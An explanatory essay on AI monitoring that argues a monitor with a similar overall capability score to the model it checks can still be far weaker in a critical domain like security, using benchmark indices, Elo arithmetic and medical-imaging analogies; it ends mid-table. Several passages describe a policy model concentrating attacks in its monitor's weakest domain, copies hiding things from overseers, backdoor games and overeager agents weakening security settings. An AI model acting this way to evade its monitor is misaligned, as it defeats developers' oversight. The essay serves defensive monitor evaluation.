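# Uneven AI capabilities and the monitor that is much weaker in one critical domain

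## What a monitor does and what an overall capability score says

AI monitoring means using one AI model, or a simpler program, to check what another AI model produces. The model that does the work is the policy model. The model or program that reads its outputs and flags those that look harmful or wrong is the monitor. Developers use monitors because people can no longer read everything that AI models write, especially in software. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* reports that the company's own AI reviewer has carried out over 60 million reviews, and that more than one in five code reviews on the platform now involve an AI agent.

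Typically, a programmer gives a task to a coding agent, a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. When the agent finishes, it submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add its change to the shared code. Before anyone merges the change, a second model reads it, perhaps runs some tests, and either lets it through or comments on what looks broken. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a reviewer model at OpenAI that reads every pull request inside the company. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

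### Counting catches and false alarms

A monitor can pass a bad change or flag a good one, and the two mistakes need separate counts. Suppose a coding agent submits 1,000 changes, 50 of them with a serious fault, and the monitor sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good changes | 95 | 855 | 950 |
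| All changes | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of bad outputs flagged (80%) and the share of good outputs passed (90%), or 85%.

Because bad changes are rare, the share of changes a monitor judges correctly is a poor measure of how well it catches bad ones. The monitor in the table is right 89.5% of the time, but a monitor that never flags anything would be right 95% of the time and catch nothing. The balanced accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

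Of the 135 flagged changes in the table, 95 are fine, so a programmer who investigates every flag wastes the effort about 70% of the time and will probably stop looking. Trębacz and colleagues think such defences usually fail this way, and they deliberately gave up some detection to get fewer false alarms. They could also shift the balance just by changing the reviewer's instructions from reporting only critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. The same model therefore has many possible detection rates, and a detection rate means very little without its false alarm rate.

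A monitor's detection rate also depends on what it has to detect. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues tested a monitor that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, the fenced-off part of the computer where it normally works. Some of their synthetic test cases involved prompt injection, where text from an outside source carries instructions that hijack the agent. The monitor refused 99.3% of the cases in which such an attack aimed to run code remotely, leak secrets or upload data. In other cases, the agent was overeager and pursued a legitimate task by, for example, weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. The monitor refused 90.3% of these, so its miss rate was about fourteen times as high (9.7% against 0.7%). It approved 99.1% of real requests inside OpenAI, so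 false alarms were rare.

Part of that difference may come from disagreement about what counts as bad. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering to the injection cases, the monitor's detection rate fell to 90.2%, but they often agreed with its judgment that the cases it let through were not serious enough to block.

### How many benchmarks become one number

Counting how many bad outputs a monitor catches requires a large set of outputs already labeled good or bad. For many kinds of failure no such set exists, so a developer choosing a monitor has to rely on the model's general capability. The usual evidence for that is benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. There are two common ways to combine benchmark scores into a single figure.

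One overall capability score is the *Engineering Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It is a weighted average, with 30% of the weight on engineering knowledge, 20% each on science and reasoning, 15% on coding by agents, and the rest on other work. The company chose these weights, and different ones could produce a different ranking.

The other way is to fit a statistical model, which helps when different AI models have scores on different benchmarks. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in it. The approach, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

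$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all three sets of values together from the table of known scores, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

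Each model gets exactly one *C*, so the formula cannot record that a model is brilliant at geometry and poor at chemistry. The fit treats the surplus on one test and the shortfall on the other as scatter around the expected score. This is a design choice. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, meant to capture a broad ability, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. The restriction becomes a problem when people are included in the comparison. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single number therefore cannot rank people and models correctly on both.

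### Why a matching score looks like enough

If a developer's coding agent has an index of 155 and a candidate monitor has an index of 154, the candidate is a comparable monitor, meaning that its overall score is close to the policy model's. Approving it would be defensible. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 in Epoch AI's data. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at spotting risky actions and at working out what the user had wanted. OpenAI checks 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models, which in March 2026 meant GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*.

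The surest way to match a monitor's skills to those of the policy model is to use the same model for both. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so Trębacz and colleagues expect their raw ability to rise in parallel. This matches the underlying skills in every domain, instead of only on average. But if a model were hiding something from the people in charge of it, a second copy might hide it too. A reader raised this objection with the OpenAI researcher who had posted *How we monitor internal coding agents*. The researcher agreed that it was a concern but still favoured the strongest models as the main monitors. The researcher added that OpenAI runs several different monitors, including older models, over each piece of work.

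So there is a good reason to use a different model as the monitor. But doing so doesn't ensure that the two models have the same skills, and the developer is back to comparing their overall scores, 155 and 154.

### Capability profiles and the word "jagged"

A capability profile lists a model's results separately for each domain instead of combining them into one score. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest three ways of choosing the domains: by cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, by practical skills such as coding and writing, or by the jobs for which people actually use the models. In their two-domain example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average for human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. The mean, 0.49, is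 far from both scores. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both, at 2.29 and 0.47, so a weakness in a profile can disappear within one model generation.

This unevenness is commonly called "jaggedness", but people noticed it before the word was in use. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible to reproduce. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and many people took it as a rule for predicting which skills AI would acquire next. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) objects that nobody has ever tested the rule, and that researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, like measuring the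 brightness of an image, or hard for both, like predicting stock prices. The pattern appears because those tasks are left out. This is a good objection to the rule, but it doesn't disprove the unevenness itself.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "jagged" in September 2023. In the study, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on realistic assignments, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. About half worked on 18 tasks that suited the model, and those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. The other half got a business problem chosen to lie beyond the model's abilities. Of the consultants working without AI, 84% solved it, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting. The "jagged technological frontier" is the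 line between the two kinds of task, and tasks on opposite sides of it can look equally hard to a person. The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026).

In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence", his name for how models could solve complex mathematical problems but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 study, replied within three minutes to point out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

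Karpathy's more useful contribution was to compare AI with people. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that knowledge and problem-solving abilities in the human brain are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes the same contrast, saying that one skill often predicts similar skills in a person but not in AI. This overstates the difference, since benchmark scores correlate strongly across models. But someone who approves a monitor on its overall score is assuming that its skills go together as a person's do. An employer who hears a candidate talk sensibly about databases likewise assumes some competence with networks, which is usually reasonable with human candidates.

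Karpathy has since offered a reason why models differ from people here. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he thinks models improve fastest at skills whose results a machine can check, because training by trial and error needs automatic feedback. If he is right, companies that train on different checkable tasks should end up with models that have different strengths.

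For monitoring, the important comparison is between the policy model and the monitor, not between either model and people. The local gap is the policy model's skill minus the monitor's skill in one domain. R&D World reports that in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. If a policy model and its monitor were both that bad at clocks, they would look equally jagged and might well miss the same mistakes, but the local gap in that domain would be zero.

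Measuring that requires comparing models with each other. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this by recalculating a model's capability from the benchmarks in a single domain, with their difficulties and slopes held fixed. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher in software engineering than their general index would suggest. They scored lower in mathematics, although Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general index.

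If the coding agent is one of these Claude models, the developer might want an independent check and pick another company's model with the same general index to review its code. The reviewer will then be worse than the agent at programming, the one skill the job requires, unless it is also unusually good at software.

In most code, a missed fault means a repair later. A critical domain is one where a single undetected failure could do serious harm, and computer security is a clear example. The general index is least informative about security because its pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch had to add 34 more to build a separate index for the subject. Two models can therefore share a general score of 155 when hardly any of the evidence behind it concerns their ability to attack or defend software. A monitor with an overall score similar to that of the model it checks may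 still be much weaker at security.

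## How equal averages can hide a large gap in one domain

Suppose an overall score is the plain average of four domain scores. A coding agent with a score of 155 and a candidate monitor with a score of 154 could then have these profiles (the numbers are invented):

| Domain | Policy model | Monitor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 152 | 158 | −6 |
| Science | 153 | 155 | −2 |
| Software engineering | 155 | 155 | 0 |
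| Security | 160 | 148 | 12 |
| Average | 155 | 154 | 1 |

The overall scores are 1 point apart, but the security scores are 12 points apart. Two models that differed by 1 point in every domain could also average 155 and 154, so a developer who compares only the averages can't tell the two cases apart.

### The local gap and the domain residual

With $P_d$ for the policy model's skill in domain *d* and $M_d$ for the monitor's, both on the same scale, the local gap is

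$$g_d = P_d - M_d$$

If the overall score gives domain *d* a weight of $w_d$, and the weights add up to 1, the difference between the two overall scores is

$$\bar{P} - \bar{M} = \sum_d w_d \, g_d$$

In an average, domains where the monitor is ahead offset domains where it is behind. The important number for safety is the largest $g_d$ in any critical domain, and a small difference in averages barely limits it. If security has 2% of the weight, a monitor that is 12 points behind there can make up the difference in the average by being a quarter of a point ahead in every other domain.

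The same arithmetic applies inside a domain. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) write the difference between two models' benchmark scores as an average of their differences at each level of difficulty. Two models can get similar scores on a benchmark made mostly of easy questions and still differ widely on hard ones. So even a security score could hide a large gap in the kind of security work that matters most.

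It helps to separate the part of a local gap that comes from general capability from the part that doesn't. Let $f_d(C)$ be the skill in domain *d* that one would expect of a model with general capability *C*. The domain residual is how far a model's actual skill is above or below that expectation:

$$r_d = \text{actual skill in } d - f_d(C)$$

The local gap is then

$$g_d = \left[ f_d(C_P) - f_d(C_M) \right] + \left[ r_d^P - r_d^M \right]$$

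where *P* and *M* stand for the policy model and the monitor. On a scale like Epoch AI's, where a typical model's domain score equals its general score, the agent in the table has a security residual of +5 and the monitor has one of −6. Of the 12-point gap, 1 point comes from general capability and 11 from the residuals. Choosing a comparable monitor makes the first bracket small but does nothing about the second. The monitor also doesn't need to be unusually bad at security for a gap to appear, since an unusually good policy model has the same effect.

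Reporting how uneven each model is wouldn't solve this. Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a model's domain scores, each measured relative to human performance. In their two-domain example, the index falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. But suppose one model is one standard deviation above people in mathematics and one below in security, and a second model is the reverse. Both have an average of 0 and an index of 1, yet they differ by two standard deviations in security.

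### Turning a gap into a chance of winning

Elo ratings, which come from chess, translate a skill gap into a chance of winning. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play games in which one model tried to defeat oversight and another tried to stop it. In one game, a model slipped a backdoor into a program and a monitor tried to spot it. They recorded how often each monitor beat each opponent and fitted ratings to the results. Each model got separate ratings as an overseer and as the model being overseen, because finding something and hiding it are different skills.

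If the policy model's rating is $g_d$ points higher than the monitor's, the monitor's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,g_d/400}}$$

With no gap, the monitor wins half the time. It wins 36% of the time with a gap of 100, 24% with a gap of 200 and 9% with a gap of 400. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 in the Elo formula are just chess conventions.

The formula works this way only if the ratings measure performance in the contest itself. A monitor and a policy model with equal scores on a security exam might not have equal chances of winning, because the task could favor one side. Engels and colleagues found that their backdoor game favored the monitors, since even the strongest attackers barely won more than half their games against the weakest monitors.

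### A weak domain in a large test set

A developer could measure the monitor's detection rate directly instead of assessing its skill. But if the test set mixes many kinds of bad output, the result is also an average.

Imagine a monitor that catches 95% of bad outputs in most domains but only 10% in cryptography, which makes up 2% of the bad outputs in the test set. Its overall detection rate is

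$$0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 10\% = 93.3\%$$

Out of 1,000 bad outputs, the monitor catches 2 of the 20 in cryptography and 931 of the 980 in other domains, or 93.3% overall. If it were as good at cryptography as at everything else, it would catch 95%. Its near-total failure in cryptography lowers the overall rate by 1.7 percentage points. Even if it caught nothing in cryptography, the overall rate would be 93.1%.

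A large weakness in one domain may lower the average score only slightly, and readers could easily blame the drop on harder test cases or a stricter setting. A monitor with a 93.3% detection rate in every domain would get the same score but be a much safer choice. Balanced accuracy hides the weakness even more because only half of it depends on the detection rate, so the same weakness lowers it by only 0.85 points.

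A domain can also be missing from the test, as cybersecurity nearly is from Epoch AI's general index. Benchmarks can have similar gaps in difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty that contains no questions, no statistical test based on that benchmark can reliably detect the improvement, however many times the developer runs the benchmark. They also analyzed 25 popular benchmarks and found that many had questions spread unevenly across difficulty levels. In 10 of them, the questions would have to move by at least 10% of the full difficulty range, on average, to be evenly spaced.

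They also have a more reassuring theorem. If a benchmark's mix of difficulties is close to the mix in real use, the benchmark can't misstate the difference between two models by much. But this assumes that the difference changes gradually as questions get harder. Domains have no such natural order, and a monitor's skill may change abruptly between, say, web security and cryptography.

### The largest of many gaps

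Even when a monitor and the model it watches are equally good on average, the monitor could be behind in any of many domains. Suppose there are 20 domains, and the gaps between the two models are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 Elo. The monitor has only about a 3% chance of being more than 187 Elo behind in any given domain. But its largest deficit across the 20 domains averages about 187 Elo, and a monitor that far behind wins about 25% of the time. With 100 domains, the largest deficit averages about 251 Elo, and a monitor that far behind wins about 19% of the time.

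These figures stay the same if the developer matches the two averages exactly, because the spread of independent normal draws around their own average doesn't depend on what that average is.

Correlation between domains makes the largest gap smaller. If every pair of gaps has a correlation of *ρ*, the expected largest gap is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected largest gap across 20 domains falls from 187 to 132 Elo, at which the monitor wins about 32% of the time. The gap shrinks because the part that all the gaps share moves them together, so it shows up in the overall scores, where a developer can see it.

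More realistically, some domains would be closely related and others barely related. For example, writing exploits and taking apart compiled programs probably require mostly the same skills. If the 20 domains fell into five groups, with identical gaps inside each group, there would be only five independent chances for a large gap. The largest gap would average 116 Elo, and at that gap the monitor would win about 34% of the time.

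The largest gap may also be somewhere harmless, such as reading clocks. If three of the 20 domains are critical and all the gaps are independent, the largest gap among those three averages 85 Elo, which gives the monitor a 38% chance. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of the three gaps exceeds 100 Elo. The danger is therefore a good deal smaller than the 187 Elo figure suggests, but still considerable for two models with identical averages.

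This assumes that gaps arise at random. A company that trains its model heavily on one skill could create a much larger gap than we would expect from a normal distribution.

### When real use differs from the test

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains why an AI system can be less reliable in use than expected from its average. He pictures the system's knowledge as the pylons of a bridge, each a point where the system has the answer. Between pylons it has to estimate from those nearby, and its errors are larger on average where the span is longer.

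Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but somebody walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span that the walker experiences is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ meters}$$

In general, the experienced average is the ordinary average multiplied by $1 + CV^2$, where *CV* is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their mean. If the pylons stand at random points, *CV* is 1 and the experienced span is twice the average. A benchmark that tests each span equally often would then understate the average error by half. Doubling the number of pylons could shrink the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker would still walk 80% of the distance on the long ones. So in this model, a better system makes smaller errors but stays just as uneven.

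The factor of two depends on random spacing, and the effect disappears when the spacing is perfectly even. Benchmarks also aren't all biased in the same direction. Gans points out that the 204 tasks in BIG-bench include many rare ones by design, so its average probably makes a system look worse than it would in ordinary use.

The working paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), also by Gans, states the condition more generally: losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organization uses most are those the system handles worst. If $b_d$ is a domain's share of the benchmark, $u_d$ its share of real use and $\ell_d$ the average loss per task there, the difference is

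$$\sum_d u_d \ell_d - \sum_d b_d \ell_d = \sum_d (u_d - b_d)\, \ell_d$$

This is positive when domains more common in use than in the test tend to have higher losses. Gans therefore wants providers to publish scores for each category of task, so organizations can weight the scores by their own use.

For a monitor, the loss is the share of bad outputs it misses, and the weights are the shares of bad outputs that fall in each domain. The monitor from the cryptography example would then perform as follows:

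| Share of bad outputs in cryptography | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|
| 2% (the test set) | 93.3% |
| 20% | 78.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

A company that builds encryption software might be near the second row just because of the work it does. An adversary would choose the last row. A policy model trying to get something past the monitor could make all its attempts in the domain where the monitor is worst, and would have no reason to spread them across domains as the test set does. The other 98% of the test results would then be irrelevant.

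Gans also considers a user who knows exactly where an AI system is weak. That user gives the system only the tasks it handles well, so unevenness does far less damage. A policy model that knew exactly where its monitor was weak would instead choose actions the monitor handles badly.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

In medical AI, good averages have hidden serious failures. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results.

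But most of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the collapse. The AUC was 0.94 for these patients and 0.77 for those without a drain. The model was therefore worse at finding the untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. A radiologist noticed the pattern only by looking through the model's mistakes.

The same team found a smaller effect in a hip fracture model, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures were only 6% of the total, so they had little influence on the overall figure, but they accounted for roughly 30% of the misses.

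Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a single label covers several distinct groups that nobody has measured separately. For a monitor, "security" could be such a label if it covers both routine software flaws and cryptography.

Regulators have partly responded. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, evaluating performance on subsets is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes another response, which is to judge or train a model by its result on the worst group instead of the average. But somebody first has to know what the groups are.

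Comparing error rates across the obvious groups may not reveal a gap. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, neither breast density nor race was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. But architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, raised the risk of a miss, even after the researchers accounted for density, race and age. An audit that compared misses only by density and race could have found nothing wrong. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to differences that hospitals don't log at all, in features of the image signal.

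Software can help find the groups of cases where a model performs poorly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically grouped X-rays by how the model represented them, then compared groups with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed-lung images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. On a set of bone X-rays, though, the method hardly separated the groups they were looking for.

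An adversary might try to exploit an AI monitor's weak spots, but patients don't choose the kind of fracture that a model is most likely to miss. The medical evidence therefore supports the claim that averages can hide weak spots, but not the claim that an adversary would look for them.

### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about a comparable monitor can be set out as follows:

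1. In at least one critical domain, the policy model is much more skilled than the monitor.
2. How much a monitor detects in a domain depends on its skill in that domain.
3. Developers approve monitors on the basis of averages, which don't reveal the gap.
4. The policy model could find the gap and use it.

If there are no large gaps in critical domains, overall scores are a good enough guide and this argument doesn't matter. The standard deviation of 100 Elo used above is an assumption, and the true figure has to be measured on real models. If it were 20 Elo, the largest of 20 independent gaps would average only 37 Elo, and the monitor would still win about 45% of the time.

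If detection doesn't depend much on skill in the domain, a large gap could be harmless. A monitor might catch a bad cryptographic change by running a test, without understanding the mathematics. The backdoor game gives this some support. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models did better as attackers mainly because their backdoors worked more often. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the monitor. But these backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, so the result may not carry over to harder cases. If it does, developers should measure detection rates and pay much less attention to whether the monitor's skills match the policy model's.

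If developers test monitors separately in each critical domain, they could find a gap before relying on the monitor. They might then add a second monitor for that domain or stop the policy model from working there. This only protects the domains they think to test, and they need enough test cases. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 520 tests without a failure barely help to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000.

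If the policy model can't find the gap, or has no tendency to use it, the danger is much smaller but doesn't disappear. In the cryptography example, 20 of 1,000 bad outputs fall in the weak domain by chance, and the monitor misses 18 of them, which would still be too many in a critical domain. A policy model that put all 1,000 there would get 900 past the monitor. Gans shows that learning where a system is reliable can take many trials when its tasks vary widely, so the policy model could be slow to find the gap.

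## How far models with similar overall scores differ in single skills

If one general ability explained almost all the differences between models, a monitor with the right overall score would have about the right level of skill in every domain. Published benchmark scores are the best available evidence on whether one ability explains that much.

### Splitting benchmark scores into components

Principal component analysis is a standard way to estimate how many separate abilities lie behind a table of scores. For example, a chart could show each model as a dot, with mathematics scores on the horizontal axis and coding scores on the vertical axis. Models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The first principal component is the direction in which the dots are most spread out, which here is along the length of the cloud.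 The second runs across the width, at right angles to the first. A model's position along the length shows roughly how good it is overall, and its position across the width shows whether it leans towards mathematics or coding.

With 30 benchmarks the chart would have 30 dimensions, but the calculation is the same. Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. The first component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most variance (the spread in the scores). The second accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on.

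Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. The analysis kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many models had no score on many of these benchmarks, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five nearest neighbors in the data.

The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch calls this component general capability because a model with a high value on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

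Even a table of random numbers produces some components by chance, so Epoch ran the same analysis on random tables of the same shape and checked which components in the real data were larger. The second component was borderline, and the later ones were about as small as those in random data.

The second component had positive weights on tests of simulated office work (0.42) and computer use (0.37 and 0.35). It had negative weights on video understanding (−0.35), visual reasoning (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26). The researcher who ran the analysis interpreted a high value as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague who saw the weights said, "it's Claude". The component was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

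### What remains after matching the overall scores

One number that captures half the variance across dozens of tests is impressive. But a developer who has picked a comparable monitor has already dealt with that half, and the local gaps are in the other half. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of *r* with general capability. Two models with equal general capability will typically differ on that benchmark by a fraction

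$$\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

of the difference between two models picked at random. If general capability accounts for half the variance, $r^2$ is 0.5 and the fraction is 71%. Matching the overall scores would then remove less than a third of the typical difference on a single benchmark.

In another set of figures from Epoch AI, overall scores predict single skills better. The median benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the typical difference between models with the same index score would be about 44% of that between models in general. The highest correlation was 0.96, which reduces the difference to 28%, and the lowest was 0.46, which reduces it only to 89%. Matching overall scores are therefore good evidence that two models are similar in some skills, but very weak evidence for others.

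These correlations probably overstate how informative an overall score is about the models a developer would choose between. One reason is that each benchmark is an input to the index. Another is that the data include models of very different ages, and Epoch points out that models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. A developer choosing a monitor is more likely to compare models released a few months apart.

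### How much of the remainder is noise

Some of the other half of the variance is noise, because benchmarks have a limited number of questions, a model's score changes from run to run, and Epoch had to estimate the missing scores. Epoch's comparison with random tables suggests that most of the smaller components could be noise. If so, a monitor that looks weak in one domain may have scored low on one test by chance, and its overall score would be a better guide to its skill in that domain than that test.

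But the comparison with random tables can only detect abilities that affect several benchmarks. If only one benchmark measures a model's unusual talent, the analysis can't separate that talent from luck. Estimating missing scores from similar cases probably also makes models look more alike than they are.

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* models each test-taker with four skills instead of one: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single index did. But this is weak evidence about how AI models differ from each other, because the fit also included several groups of people, whose strengths are so unlike the models' that they alone would require extra dimensions. The data were also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available, and without further assumptions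 about how the test-takers rank, repeated runs produced different sets of skills.

Comparing results task by task could show whether two models have different strengths. KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks* compares Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 223 professional tasks in fields such as finance and strategy. Claude passed 61 and GPT passed 47, but only 26 of those tasks were the same. KWBench is wrong to argue that such a small overlap can't be noise, because random failures would also reduce the overlap. If each model had passed tasks at random, they would have shared about 13. The 26 shared passes show that the two models tend to find the same tasks easier, but not how many of the other 56 passes came from differences in skill. Running each model twice would help, because the overlap between a model's own two runs would show how much luck contributes.

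A bigger problem with the noise objection is that hardly any of these benchmarks test the skills that would make a gap dangerous. The current Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0.1, combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. None of the nine is devoted to breaking ciphers, writing exploits or finding hidden messages. Even if every residual in the published data were noise, that would only show that models are evenly skilled at what the benchmarks cover.

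The missing data doesn't prove that the gaps are large, either. Whether skill in an untested domain follows the overall score depends on why benchmark scores rise together.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

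AI has looked like both the contingent world and the deep world at different times. AlphaGo fit the contingent world because it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models looked more like the deep world, since training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them better than specialized systems at many language tasks.

The two worlds can produce the same benchmark scores but very different monitors. In the deep world, a monitor with the right overall score would also have roughly the right level of skill at untested tasks, such as breaking an unfamiliar cipher. In the contingent world, that would hold only for skills that both developers had worked on. If one company trained its model heavily on exploit writing and the other didn't, the gap between their models in that skill could be very large, and an index made of tests that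 every company trains for wouldn't reveal it.

Epoch counts the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch thinks developers' spending on specialized training data is better evidence, because in a fully deep world they wouldn't need so much of it. But this isn't decisive, since practice in one area could still help a great deal in others.

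However, Epoch AI found that correlations between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, were nearly as high as those within a category. We would expect this in the deep world, but it could also happen in the contingent world if every developer improves everything at about the same pace.

A better test would be to give models a task unlike anything in their training and check whether the scores follow general capability. Epoch AI suggests this but sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. And benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention, which would make models look more uneven than they are.

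The truth is probably somewhere between the two worlds, in which case a spike in one skill has a few likely causes. One is training data, because a model that has read far more about a subject will tend to know it better. Another, which Karpathy emphasizes, is automatic checking. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest, as possibilities to investigate, that training on rewards a machine can verify may make a model more uneven, and that more or different data in the first stage of training may make it less so. Exploit writing could be prone to such spikes, since a program can check whether an attack worked. The third cause is the developer's priorities, because a company decides which data to buy and which skills to reward.

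### The jaggedness index and its human baseline

To calculate their jaggedness index, Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, first compare a model's score on each task with human scores:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task *i*, $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below people. Values beyond a limit, for example 3 or −3, are clipped to that limit so that one extreme result can't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of the clipped values across *N* tasks:

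$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

The raw scores behind their Gemini example are as follows:

| Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |

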